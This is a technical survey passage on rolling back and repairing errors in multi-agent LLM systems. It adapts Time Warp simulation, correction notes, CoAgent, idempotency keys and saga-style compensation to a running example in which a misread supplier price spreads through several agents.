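*Virtual Time* (Jefferson, 1985) describes Time Warp, a way to run one large simulation on many processors. Each process simulates one part of the system, and every message carries the simulated time at which its receiver must handle it. Processes don't wait for each other, so a message can arrive with an earlier time than events its receiver has already simulated. The receiver then rolls back to just before that time, however far that is, and works forward again.

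A process that rolls back may have already sent messages that are now wrong. It cancels each one with an *anti-message*, a copy that differs only in a marker identifying it as a cancellation. When an anti-message meets its original, both disappear. If the receiver has already acted on the original, it has to roll back too and send anti-messages of its own. *Parallel Discrete Event Simulation with Erlang* (2012) notes that this can set off a cascade of rollbacks.

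The cascade runs only forward, as in the second rule, because each process keeps the messages it has received and can handle them again without forcing the senders to go back too. No process can return to a point before *global virtual time*, the earliest simulated time of any event still waiting. Agents have no such limit, because a silent error isn't a waiting event and can come to light at any time.

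Jefferson's original method, now called aggressive cancellation, sends anti-messages as soon as a process rolls back. *Lazy cancellation*, which *Transaction-Oriented Simulation In Ad Hoc Grids* (2009) credits to Gafni, delays them. According to a 2007 paper with the same main title, the process keeps a list of the messages it sent the first time, works forward again, and sends anti-messages only for those it didn't produce the second time.

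In some simulations, the choice between aggressive and lazy cancellation decides whether the program makes any progress. The 2009 paper describes an item that goes from one process to another and back with no simulated time passing. With aggressive cancellation, the first process rolls back and withdraws the item. The second must then roll back and withdraw what it returned, which makes the first roll back again, and neither ever advances. With lazy cancellation, the first process reruns before withdrawing anything and produces the same item as before, so the second doesn't have to roll back.

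In the example, lazy cancellation would start with R reading the price again. The new price differs from the old one, so the harness withdraws m4 and A works forward from minute 19. A asks for the same certificates, and the harness finds those requests on its list, so it neither withdraws nor resends them. But A's new instruction gives a different supplier, so the harness withdraws m5 and B must roll back as well. If R had misread a detail that made no difference to A's instruction, the cascade would have stopped at A, and B and C would have kept all their work.

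While A works forward again, B and C still have the old message, m5. In a simulation, leaving it in place risks only some wasted computation, but an agent like C might email another customer in the meantime. The harness therefore has to stop B and C from acting outside the system until it knows whether m5 still stands.

The other difference is randomness. Jefferson defines an event as a deterministic computation, so a process rerun with unchanged inputs sends exactly the same messages. An agent may word the same request differently each time, so a harness that withdrew every message whose wording changed would withdraw nearly all of them. The harness can instead compare the fields that matter, such as the supplier, quantity and price. Sherlock, a system that lets agents run ahead while a check on their input is pending, uses an equivalence test for a similar purpose.

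A second run may also change the decision by chance. A might choose a different supplier even if the price had been right all along, and the harness would then withdraw a good order. Checking the old instruction against the corrected price first, as the third rule suggests, would avoid that.

Predicted values rarely match real ones exactly, but a small difference may not require a rollback. Bush's *Active Virtual Network Management Protocol* adapts Time Warp to predict the state of a computer network. A process works ahead using predicted values, compares them with the real ones when they arrive, and rolls back only if the difference exceeds a set tolerance.

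With agents, the size of a difference does not reliably predict its effect. When Khan changed values in a task that required a choice between three priority levels, small changes that stayed on the same side of a boundary did not affect the decision, while changes that crossed a boundary almost always did. The company in the example audits purchases over 5,000 euros. Prices of 9.90 and 10.10 euros differ by only 2%, but 500 parts cost 4,950 euros at the lower price and 5,050 at the higher one, which requires an audit.

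## Correcting an agent and running it again

Once the operator knows which agents need correcting, the harness has to replace the wrong price in their work with the right one. It can *cut* an agent's context back to just before the bad message arrived, or keep the context and add a *correction* at the end. Either way, the agent then runs again and may act differently the second time.

### What each method loses

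Cutting A's context just before minute 19 also removes its record of the certificate requests. If the harness instead adds a message that the price is 21 euros, not 12, A keeps that record. But its context then contains both prices, a total of 6,000 euros calculated from the wrong price, and an instruction to buy, so A has to recognise which of its conclusions no longer hold.

The harness can also edit the false statement in place. *ACR* (2026) describes a system for long conversations that can either cut back to the last clean state or have a checker find and rewrite false claims. If the harness changed the price in message m4 from 12 to 21, A's later calculation would no longer follow from that price, so the harness would have to edit the calculation too.

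Removing one item is easier when an agent keeps its conclusions as a list of separate entries. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, studied assistants that turn a user's answers into a list of constraints. In one example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant stores "before 6 p.m.", which rules out every suitable flight. When the user rejects a proposal, their method, LOCI, estimates the probability that each stored constraint $i$ has ruled out what the user wants:

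$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

$b(x)$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if $x$ satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. LOCI deletes constraints with high scores, asks the user about those with medium scores and keeps the rest. In free-form conversations, it reached the right answer with 46% to 79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative tested. An assistant that started over would have had to ask for the destination and budget again.

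### Do models act on a correction?

A correction works only if the model stops relying on the old claim and keeps whatever else is still sound. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the candidate's priority and asked again.

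When the withdrawal meant that a different candidate should win, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When the same candidate should still win, because that candidate also had the highest score, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Many dropped the conclusion along with the reason for it. Writing out brief reasoning first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Asking the models to review the remaining evidence added an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four tasks in cases where the answer should have stayed the same.

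When a fact has two sources, withdrawing one can undo a sound decision. If the operator withdraws R's message that a part is in stock, A may drop the supplier even though the supplier's own email still confirms the stock. Models also make the opposite mistake of keeping an answer that should change. On a task that involved tracking a changing situation, the models did slightly worse when the answer should have changed (56.4%) than when it should have stayed the same (64.5%).

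Models have more trouble when nobody points out what a new fact affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for a commuting plan. The best model tested got 55.2% of the questions right, and models often found the new fact but failed to act on it. They had more difficulty with knock-on effects, such as the broken leg's effect on the commute, than with direct changes to the same fact. In the example of agents A and B, a correction that mentions only the price leaves A to work out that its supplier choice, total and instruction to B are all in doubt.

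*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) tested a separate repair step that revises a draft reply to reflect changes in memory. The step raised the score on STALE from 0.686 to 0.736 but made no difference on a harder set of cases. *Supersede* (2026) found that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap in keeping facts up to date, although training nearly doubled a small model's accuracy.

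Agents can also repeat an action that no longer works. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some commands stop being valid partway through a task. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash still tried an invalid command an average of 0.93 times per task, and agents on Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times. Persistent memory reduced both averages but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

In a group, an agent has to weigh a correction against messages from other agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied discussions in which one agent gave false testimony. Of the agents that received both the true and the false account, fewer than 45% voted for the true one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that a wrong message can make an agent more likely to give that specific wrong answer, even when the agent has enough evidence to answer correctly. Neither experiment marked the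 false message as withdrawn, so both are stronger evidence against adding the right figure without comment than against correcting the wrong one explicitly.

The later a correction comes, the more material has been built on the error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, intervened at three points in a group's work and counted the rounds of wrong context that had accumulated by then. The count rose from 1.0 at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, but the count measures how much needs correcting, not how often corrections fail.

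The argument for cutting an agent's earlier text is that it would otherwise compete with the correction. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) looked at maths problems whose details arrive over several turns, a format that lowers models' accuracy. Removing a model's own earlier replies restored some of the lost accuracy, partly because details the model had invented no longer carried over from turn to turn.

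The cut has to come early enough for the rerun to have a good chance of succeeding. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by a small model at competition maths problems, cut each attempt at ten points and let the model continue 16 times from each. In the attempts shown, continuations from early cuts often succeeded and those from later cuts rarely did, with the success rate dropping sharply at some point rather than gradually.

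### A clean context and an uncorrected world

Cutting also removes the evidence of what the agent has changed outside its context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the history looks correct but the world isn't in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up a value for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had stored a wrong value. They edited the history in different ways, always leaving the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They checked the next two or three squares that still needed a correct value, usually including the one with the wrong value.

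| History given to the model | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With a neutral note added | 51% |
| With a note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had stored the right value | 44% |

The note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, but only the note helped. The rewritten history gave a model no sign that the square still needed fixing. That can't fully explain the result, because most of the loss was on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues couldn't explain why. The note was also a message from the user, while the rewriting changed the agent's own action, and models may treat the two differently.

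Among the versions of the note tested, one with only the right value kept most of the benefit, while one that named the mistake without giving a replacement had no clear effect. So the harness should tell A that the price is 21 euros, not just that 12 is wrong. It should also list the other conclusions that need attention, because more than three quarters of the full note's gain was on the square it named.

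The second experiment varied the state of a database as well as the history. After an agent changed the database, the researchers kept or removed the change and gave the next model a receipt reporting success or failure. The table shows how often that model then completed its whole task.

| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

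The models did better when the receipt was true. The bottom right cell resembles B's situation after a rollback, when the order exists but B doesn't know about it. In tasks where the change had added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The false receipt stated that no data had changed, so an agent whose context lacks the order might repeat it less often.

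These results favour combining the two methods. The harness can remove the wrong price from B's context and then add a note that the supplier already has an order for 500 parts. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### CoAgent: correction by notice

CoAgent, the system Lyu and colleagues built for agents that share files and servers, relies on corrections wherever it can. It works roughly as follows:

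1. At launch, CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order. The final result must be the same as if they had run one after another in that order.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and what it changes.
3. When an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context.
4. The later agent judges whether its plan relied on the old value. If so, it repairs only the affected steps, and otherwise it carries on.
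5. If two changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them itself, using an inverse that each tool prepared before acting.
6. No agent can commit until it has dealt with its pending notices.

Notices travel only from earlier agents to later ones because two-way notices might never stop. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 8. One agent must set $x$ to half of $y$, and the other must set $y$ to half of $x$. If they act at the same time, both values become 4. Each agent then receives notice of the other's change and halves its own value again, and this continues indefinitely. With a fixed order, the first agent sets $x$ to 4 and receives no notice about $y$. The second receives notice that $x$ is 4, sets $y$ to 2 and stops.

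Lyu and colleagues tried several methods on the server cluster case from the start of this report, in which one agent copied a faulty version of a program just before another agent repaired it.

| Method | Time | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks on anything an agent has read or changed | 53.1 s | Yes |
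| Restart an agent when its inputs have changed | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |

With CoAgent, the repair reached the service 15.7 seconds into the run, and the copying agent received a notice. The agent read the version again, worked out that only the version setting in its copy was wrong, and fixed it with one command, keeping the rest of its work. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when the agent had to start over.

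The full test used ten such workloads, five from simulated office work and five from server administration, each designed to make two agents conflict. Compared with running the agents one after the other, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locks gave almost no speedup (1.04 times) because agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other. Restarting was slower than running the agents one after the other (0.93 times as fast) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly.

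In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The proof that CoAgent gives the right result assumes this never happens. Larger jobs would involve more notices. If agents had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of at least one mistake in ten notices would be about 40%. The agents in these tests ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better.

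CoAgent resolves conflicts between agents that each do their own job properly. It wouldn't have caught R's misreading, because nobody changed the supplier's price, so there was no conflicting write to announce. If the operator found the error and corrected the price in a shared file that A had read, CoAgent could announce the correction in the same way. But the correction would have to come before the agents committed, because CoAgent then deletes the data it saved to undo their changes.

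### When the second run gives a different answer

Classical replay relies on a process behaving the same way when given the same inputs, but a new model call may behave differently. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and Khan notes in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* that even always choosing the most likely token doesn't make the output fully repeatable.

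The restored context can also mean something different the second time. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in saved agent states that depended on something outside those states. If a context refers to "the latest price list", for example, the agent may open a newer file after a restore. They recommend saving exact references instead.

Rerunning an agent can produce a different answer and start a second cascade, which destroys sound work that the original error didn't affect. Suppose the harness can't cut R's context and has to restore R's checkpoint from minute 5, before R sent the supplier list. R writes the list again and leaves out the supplier that A had asked about, though neither list contains an error. A still has the old list, which isn't in R's new history, so A must go back to before minute 8. Suppose a fifth agent had also received the old list and checked every supplier's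 delivery times. It never saw the wrong price, but some of its work is about a supplier that is no longer on the list, and any agent that used those delivery times must reconsider too.

Even a small chance of a different answer adds up. If a step has probability $p$ of turning out differently with the same input, the probability that at least one of $n$ rerun steps changes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, this exceeds one half at 14 steps. So going back a little further than necessary, to guard against dating the error too late, has a drawback besides the repeated model calls.

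Recording model outputs prevents much of this. The harness saves each model reply and tool result, then returns them during a replay instead of calling the model or tool again. According to Khan, durable-execution engines, which companies use to run long jobs that must survive crashes, already enforce this kind of replay. In the example, R would get its original supplier list back, and neither A nor the fifth agent would have to redo anything.

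But the recording can be replayed only up to the point of correction. R's saved reply from minute 17 contains the misreading, so R needs a new model call there. Every later call by A has 21 euros in its context instead of 12, so none of A's saved replies from then on answers the same input. The harness could still reuse A's request for certificates if it could establish that A hadn't used the price, but that requires judging what A relied on, not just comparing text. A recording also can't show what A would have decided at the right price, because A never made that decision. And if the fault lies in an agent's plan, replaying the recording reproduces the plan.

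### Requests that are nearly the same

To prevent duplicates, many services give each request an *idempotency key*, a label that lets them recognise a repeat. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that computes the key from chosen fields of the request. If the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the service returns the result of the first request and does nothing else.

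This works well when a program sends an identical request twice. But an agent's model writes the request from scratch each time, and Wang and colleagues point out that the new version may differ in content or form and so may not match the old key. If the key covers the free-text description of B's order, even a small change of wording makes it a new order.

Using fewer fields creates the opposite problem. Suppose the key covers only the supplier and the part, and B's corrected order is for 300 parts instead of 500. The service treats the new order as a repeat and returns the original receipt for 500 parts, which B may accept as confirmation of the correction.

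It is safer for the harness to assign the purchase an identifier when A first decides on it, store it outside the agents' contexts, and attach it again after a rollback. Even this fails if A switches to another supplier, whose system has no record of the identifier. The harness must therefore keep its own list of outside actions, exclude that list from rollback, and check it before letting B order again.

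### Messages and helpers left over from the first run

A rollback doesn't stop messages already in transit. Suppose the network had delayed m4, which carried R's wrong price, until after the operator restored R. If A received m4 after R's new answer, A might take 12 euros to be the latest price.

R misread at its event 4 and sent m4 at its event 5, so the harness restores R to its state just after event 3. When R runs again, its new reading and new answer are also events 4 and 5, so event numbers alone can't distinguish the new answer from the old one. The classical remedy is to number each restart and include that number in every message. The old answer then has restart number 0, and the new one has 1.

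The harness then announces that R's restart 1 began after event 3. From then on, it discards any message from R with restart number 0 and an event number above 3. It would still deliver a delayed copy of m2, because R sent m2 at event 2, which the rollback kept. If a message with restart number 1 arrives before the announcement, the harness holds it until the announcement identifies the older messages that the restart cancelled.

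Helpers need the same check. Suppose A had started a helper at minute 20 to arrange delivery for parts at 12 euros. Cutting A's context to before minute 19 removes A's record of the helper, but the helper keeps running. It may send A a report that A doesn't expect, or write to the supplier itself. The harness can label the helper with A's restart number and the event at which A started it, and block the helper once a rollback has removed that event. The check has to cover tool calls as well as messages, since a supplier can't tell which restart an email belongs to. The check can't undo a call that the helper has already made.

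Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025) report this problem in their own system, *COCO*, which checks agents' outputs in the background while the agents keep working. When it finds an error, it restarts the work from the faulty agent, but the original run also continues. The paper lists the wasted resources as a limitation. If both runs could place orders, the company might also get two sets of parts.

Restart numbers identify the sender of a message but not the origin of its contents. If A tells another agent that R found a price of 12 euros, the message carries A's restart number, not R's. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents can remember and repeat a false claim after its source has stopped making it. To catch claims repeated this way, the harness has to add restart numbers to the vector clocks described earlier,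 so that A's message also shows which run of R it depends on.

### Should the agent know why it was restored?

An agent restored without an explanation of its mistake may repeat it if the cause, such as a confusing layout on the supplier's page, is still there.

COCO gives the restored agent a diagnosis containing the reason for the failure, instructions for avoiding it and the failed output. The agent gets one attempt at a correction, so the checker and the agent can't go back and forth. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of the diagnosis with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows average scores on a set of arithmetic problems and a set of programming problems.

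| | No diagnosis | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No step-by-step reasoning | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.5% | 72.2% |

Without reasoning, the diagnosis made the results slightly worse. Liang and colleagues think the failed output confused the model, as a wrong claim left in the context would. With reasoning, the diagnosis raised the result on the programming problems from 73.0% to 74.4% but didn't help on the arithmetic. Reasoning made more difference than the diagnosis. The models had only 8 billion parameters, and the differences are too small to show whether a stronger agent should see its failed output.

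There is better evidence for telling an agent the right value, as in the grid experiment, and some evidence against telling it nothing. Pakhomov and colleagues report that in an experiment by Gumaan with very small models, the models repeated a failed call most often when the failed step was deleted and they retried from a clean context.

In the example, each agent needs different information. R needs to be told that its earlier reading of the page was wrong and that it should check the figure a second way, but it doesn't need to be shown "12 euros" again. A made no mistake of its own, so it needs only the right price and a list of the certificate requests it has already sent. B needs to be told that the supplier already has an order for 500 parts, and C that a customer has accepted a quote based on the wrong cost. Otherwise, B and C would resume work as if there were no order and no accepted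 quote.

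## Actions that have already left the system

By minute 40, the harness can remove the wrong price from every context and tell the agents what they did because of it. But the supplier will still expect 10,500 euros and the customer will still expect the price in C's quote, so someone has to deal with each of these separately.

### What can still be done

The remedy depends on whether the company controls what it changed, and on whether anybody has relied on the change since.

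| Kind of effect | What remains possible | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The company restores the old state itself, at almost no cost | The audit flag from minute 24 |
| Compensable at a cost | A new action cancels most of the effect but leaves a fee or a delay | The order for 500 parts, until the supplier ships them |
| Irreversible | Nothing removes the effect | The emails requesting safety certificates |
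| Already acted on by someone else | The company can ask, explain or pay | The quote, which the customer accepted at minute 36 |

The flag and the certificate requests were sound, so the company can leave them alone. The flag is reversible because it is in the company's own records.

Effects tend to move down the table as time passes. A supplier might cancel an order for free in the first hour, charge a fee until it ships the goods, and accept only returns after that. The company could normally have withdrawn C's quote, but the customer accepted it after three minutes, which made it an agreement. This was 19 minutes after R's misreading, and the check found the error at 23 minutes. If the check had found it five minutes sooner, the company would not have had to negotiate.

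When an agent tries to repair something, it matters whether an action can be safely repeated or reordered, as well as whether it can be reversed. Trofimov and Novikov point out that additions to a counter can safely be reordered but not repeated, while deleting a file can safely be repeated but not reordered. Compensations differ in the same way. If B isn't sure that its cancellation of order 7315 got through, it can safely cancel again, but it can't safely repeat a refund of 500 euros.

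Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, set a strict standard for a successful compensation. Take a mistaken transaction $T$, the later transactions $D$ that depended on it, and a compensation $C$. The compensation is *sound* if the whole history ends in the same state as some history containing only $D$:

$$\text{result}(T, D, C) = \text{result}(D)$$

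Suppose a shop reserves its last lamp by mistake, turns away a customer who wants one, and then cancels the reservation. The stock count is right again, but the compensation isn't sound, because the shop would have sold the lamp without the mistake. A cancellation fee would also make the compensation unsound. Most compensations available to B and C will be unsound, so the practical aim is to get reasonably close to how things would have been without the mistake.

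### How compensation goes wrong

Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight ways in which outside effects can be inconsistent with what a group of agents decided. Their model separates what happened in the world from what the agents' software has recorded. For example, an order either exists or it doesn't, but the software may record the outcome as confirmed, failed or unknown. An effect *survives* if it took place and nothing has neutralised it.

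Four of the eight problems can occur without a rollback. A retry can produce the same effect twice, a job can finish even though a required effect never happened, an effect can happen before the decision behind it is final, and two independent runs can make conflicting changes to the same thing. The other four are likely when a rollback spreads through a group of agents that have been acting outside the system.

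*Uncompensated residue* is an effect that remains after the agents have abandoned the job it belonged to. In the paper's example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight remains booked because it isn't refundable. The term also covers effects that remain because a compensation was never carried out or only partly worked, such as a refund minus a fee.

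*Contaminated speculation* occurs when one branch relies on an effect from another branch that later disappears, as in the earlier case of invitations to a room whose reservation another branch cancelled. It is the outside-world version of a database transaction reading a value that was never committed. In the example, C might quote Friday delivery because the first supplier has the parts in stock. If B cancels that order and nobody tells C, the company has promised a date it may not be able to meet. To prevent this, the software has to track which effects depend on which, and must not commit a dependent effect until the one it relies on is settled.

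*Phantom compensation* looks similar, but the surviving effect belongs to an outsider. Both cases fit the same formula, in which effect $x$ depended on effect $e$:

$$\text{dep}(x \leftarrow e) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{survives}(e) \;\wedge\; \text{survives}(x)$$

In contaminated speculation, $x$ is something the company's own agents did, so they may be able to compensate for it too. In phantom compensation, $x$ might be the customer telling another manufacturer that its bid has lost. The company can withdraw its quote, but the other bid may no longer be available. The company's agents can't undo the rejection with a tool call, because the customer made it. The only protection is to control when outsiders first see the effect.

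The last of the four is *orphaned compensation*, compensating for something that may never have happened. Suppose B's order request had timed out. If B claims a refund and the supplier never received the order, the refund is itself a mistake. Without an order number, B might also ask the supplier to cancel "our latest order", which could be a valid one from last week. Trofimov and Novikov count such a compensation as a violation even if it turns out to have been needed, because the agent acted without knowing whether it was. A refund tool that first checks for the payment, and does nothing if there wasn't one, avoids the problem even though the agent still doesn't know what happened.

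The outcome of a database transaction can also be in doubt, but only until the participants run a recovery protocol to share it. A supplier's ordering system runs no such protocol with B, so the outcome stays in doubt until the supplier offers some way to resolve it.

The catalogue leaves out planning errors such as booking the wrong city, and R's misreading is the same sort of mistake. It also treats each job as either committed or aborted. If the purchase counted as committed when the customer accepted the quote, nothing was wrong with the surviving order at minute 40 by these definitions. The catalogue covers errors found late only if someone treats the discovery as an abort, which makes the order residue from that point on.

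### Limits over tools that someone else owns

Suppose again that B's order timed out and the supplier offers no way to check. If B repeats the order, it may buy the parts twice. If B carries on, C may promise the customer parts that nobody has ordered. If B cancels, it may be cancelling an order that was never placed, and if it gives up, it may leave behind an order that nobody knows about. Waiting avoids all of these, but then the job never finishes. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no software on B's side can solve this. The supplier has to provide a status query, a receipt that B can retrieve later, or a way to repeat a request and get the original result.

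Agent B's system also can't ensure by itself that changes at two suppliers either both happen or both fail. To move a company's parts order to a cheaper supplier, B must cancel one order and place another. If B cancels the old order and crashes before placing the new one, the company has no parts coming. If B places the new order first and crashes before cancelling the old one, the company has twice as many parts coming as it needs. To prevent this, both suppliers would have to support a preparation step, in which each promises to carry out its part, before either change becomes final.

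Repair has two further limits. If two agents have made conflicting changes and neither change can be undone, there is no general way to reach the state the agents would have produced by working one at a time. And once an outsider has seen an effect and reacted to it, compensation can't undo the reaction. These limits follow informally from the catalogue's definitions, and Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs to future work.

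The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's owner use four standard hints to tell agents whether the tool only reads, may destroy something, can be called repeatedly without harm, and deals with the outside world. On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov copied the protocol's official registry and asked all 9,234 remotely accessible servers for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

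Among the tools, 74.0% set at least one hint and 61.7% set all four. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on each. Without that publisher, the figures fall to 52.8% and 30.3%. The hint about destruction is meaningful only for tools that do more than read. Only 12.9% of all tools do more than read and set this hint, and 3.1% were marked as able to destroy something.

More complete labelling wouldn't help much. Ruling out each of the eight anomalies requires a particular capability from the tool, and the four hints can't fully describe any of these capabilities. They come closest with protection against repeated calls. A tool can declare that repeating a call is harmless, but no hint can specify an idempotency key. The hints also give B no information about which tool cancels an order, how long cancellation is possible, or what it costs.

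The protocol gained an experimental feature in November 2025 that gives an agent a handle for a long-running request, which the agent can use later to check how the request ended. This would help with a timeout, unless the reply containing the handle is lost. Cancelling such a request asks the tool to stop but doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

The census recorded what tools declare but didn't call the tools. Some tools probably do more than they declare, such as rejecting duplicate orders. A developer who reads the supplier's documentation can use such behavior, but an agent that finds the tool through the standard hints can't.

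### Sagas run by agents

Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas are still the basis of most work on compensation. If each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$ and the job breaks off after step $j$, the whole history is

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may have used the result of an earlier one. For example, a hotel booking that depends on a flight should be cancelled before the flight. Other programs can see each step's result as soon as that step commits, even if the saga later fails. This makes sagas practical for long jobs, but it also lets outsiders act on results that the saga will later compensate.

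Traditionally, a programmer decides the steps in advance and writes a compensation for each. Agents often choose their steps as they go, so the compensations have to come from somewhere else.

In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), the model takes a description of the job and generates a plan, an agent for each step and a second agent that can compensate for that step. A separate validation agent checks each result before the other agents receive it. When a check fails, SagaLLM uses its record of dependencies to find the affected steps, compensates for them in reverse order and replans that part of the job. In a travel booking, for example, cancelling the flight also triggers a review of the hotel and the train.

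The experiments, from March 2025, tested planning more than compensation, since nobody booked or paid for anything and cancelling meant changing a timetable. In one, friends had to collect people from an airport and run errands before a wedding, and a traffic accident then tripled journey times near the airport. By the original schedule, a driver called Pat had reached the airport at 12:40. DeepSeek R1's new plan, made at 1:00, changed this past event and had Pat leaving the wedding venue for the airport at 1:05. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent such errors, and Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly.

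Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the recovery away from the model as far as they can. RAC is an addition to existing agent software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, it works as follows:

1. If the fault looks temporary, RAC waits and tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for another tool that could do the job.
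3. If that fails too, it goes through the log from the latest action to the earliest and compensates for each one.
4. It adds a report of what it did to the agent's context.

RAC takes the compensations from the developer's settings or from an extra label that it defines for Model Context Protocol tools. If neither exists, it asks a model to find them. The report in the last step is a sensible addition because agents in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues did better with a true record of what had changed than with a false one.

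On simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both had success rates between 97% and 100%, but handing a request to a human could also count as success. In the telecoms tasks, SagaLLM had a success rate of 100% although it completed only 2% of the jobs, while RAC completed 99%.

Perera and colleagues then added three harder problems whose descriptions didn't mention the failures the agent would face. In the first, factory machines break down briefly, and the agent only needs to retry. In the second, they break down for good, so the agent has to give up without leaving anything half done. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. Each cell in the table gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4.

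| Problem | Ordinary agent, told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief breakdowns | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Cancel two flights | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight problem is the closest to B's situation, and no method solved it in any run with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for the cases where GPT-5.4 did worse, though three runs are too few to tell. Their comparison with SagaLLM also calls for caution, because they couldn't get its published code to run and tested a version they had repaired themselves.

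The wrong kind of recovery could cause a lot of unnecessary work. In an extra run, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits for the problem with permanent breakdowns. The system carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could have been a cancellation with a real supplier. It went through ten rounds of planning and used 5 million tokens before it stopped without a solution.

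RAC has weaknesses, most of which its developers acknowledge. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This avoids errors over harmless tools, such as one that prints a line of text, but it also means that RAC assumes a payment has no side effects if there is no refund tool. RAC also undoes the whole job and can't yet undo only part of it. Trofimov and Novikov note that it doesn't protect against duplicates, so retrying a booking that timed out after going through could create a second one.

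RAC starts when a tool call fails or when a user-written check finds a problem. Every tool call in the example succeeded. Someone would have to find R's error and then start the rollback by hand.

### Cancelling the order and correcting the quote

Suppose C quoted 10,000 euros for a job that uses the 500 parts and has 2,500 euros of other costs. With parts at 12 euros each, the company would have made 1,500 euros. At the real price of 21 euros, it loses 3,000. At the other supplier's price of 15 euros, it would break even. The first supplier will cancel the order for a fee of 500 euros, but only before it ships the parts this evening.

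A saga would cancel the quote first, because C sent it after B placed the order and based it on that order. But the company needs the customer's agreement to cancel an accepted quote, and the customer may not answer until tomorrow. By then the supplier will have shipped the parts.

It is therefore worth checking whether cancelling the order is right whatever the customer says.

| | Customer insists on the quote | Customer agrees to drop the deal |
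|---|---|---|
| Keep the order | Loses 3,000 euros | Owes 10,500 euros for parts it may not need |
| Cancel the order | Loses 500 euros, buying from the other supplier | Loses 500 euros |

Unless the company could use or resell the parts for nearly their full price, cancelling is better in both cases. The parts order should therefore be cancelled first, even though a saga usually undoes its steps in reverse. Reversing the sequence ensures that no remaining step depends on a cancelled one, but it doesn't account for deadlines or who has to agree.

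A reasonable sequence for the whole repair would be:

1. Stop B and C from acting outside, and ask the supplier whether the order exists and has shipped.
2. Tell the customer that the quote contains an error and that details will follow.
3. Ask the other supplier to reserve 500 parts at 15 euros for two days.
4. Cancel the first order, using its order number.
5. Send the customer a proposal, then confirm or release the reservation according to the answer.

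The reservation comes before the cancellation because, if the other supplier has run out, cancelling first could leave the company owing the customer a job with no parts to do it. The early warning to the customer costs nothing and may stop them from turning down another manufacturer that afternoon. It shouldn't include a new price yet, because the company won't know its costs until it hears back about the cancellation.

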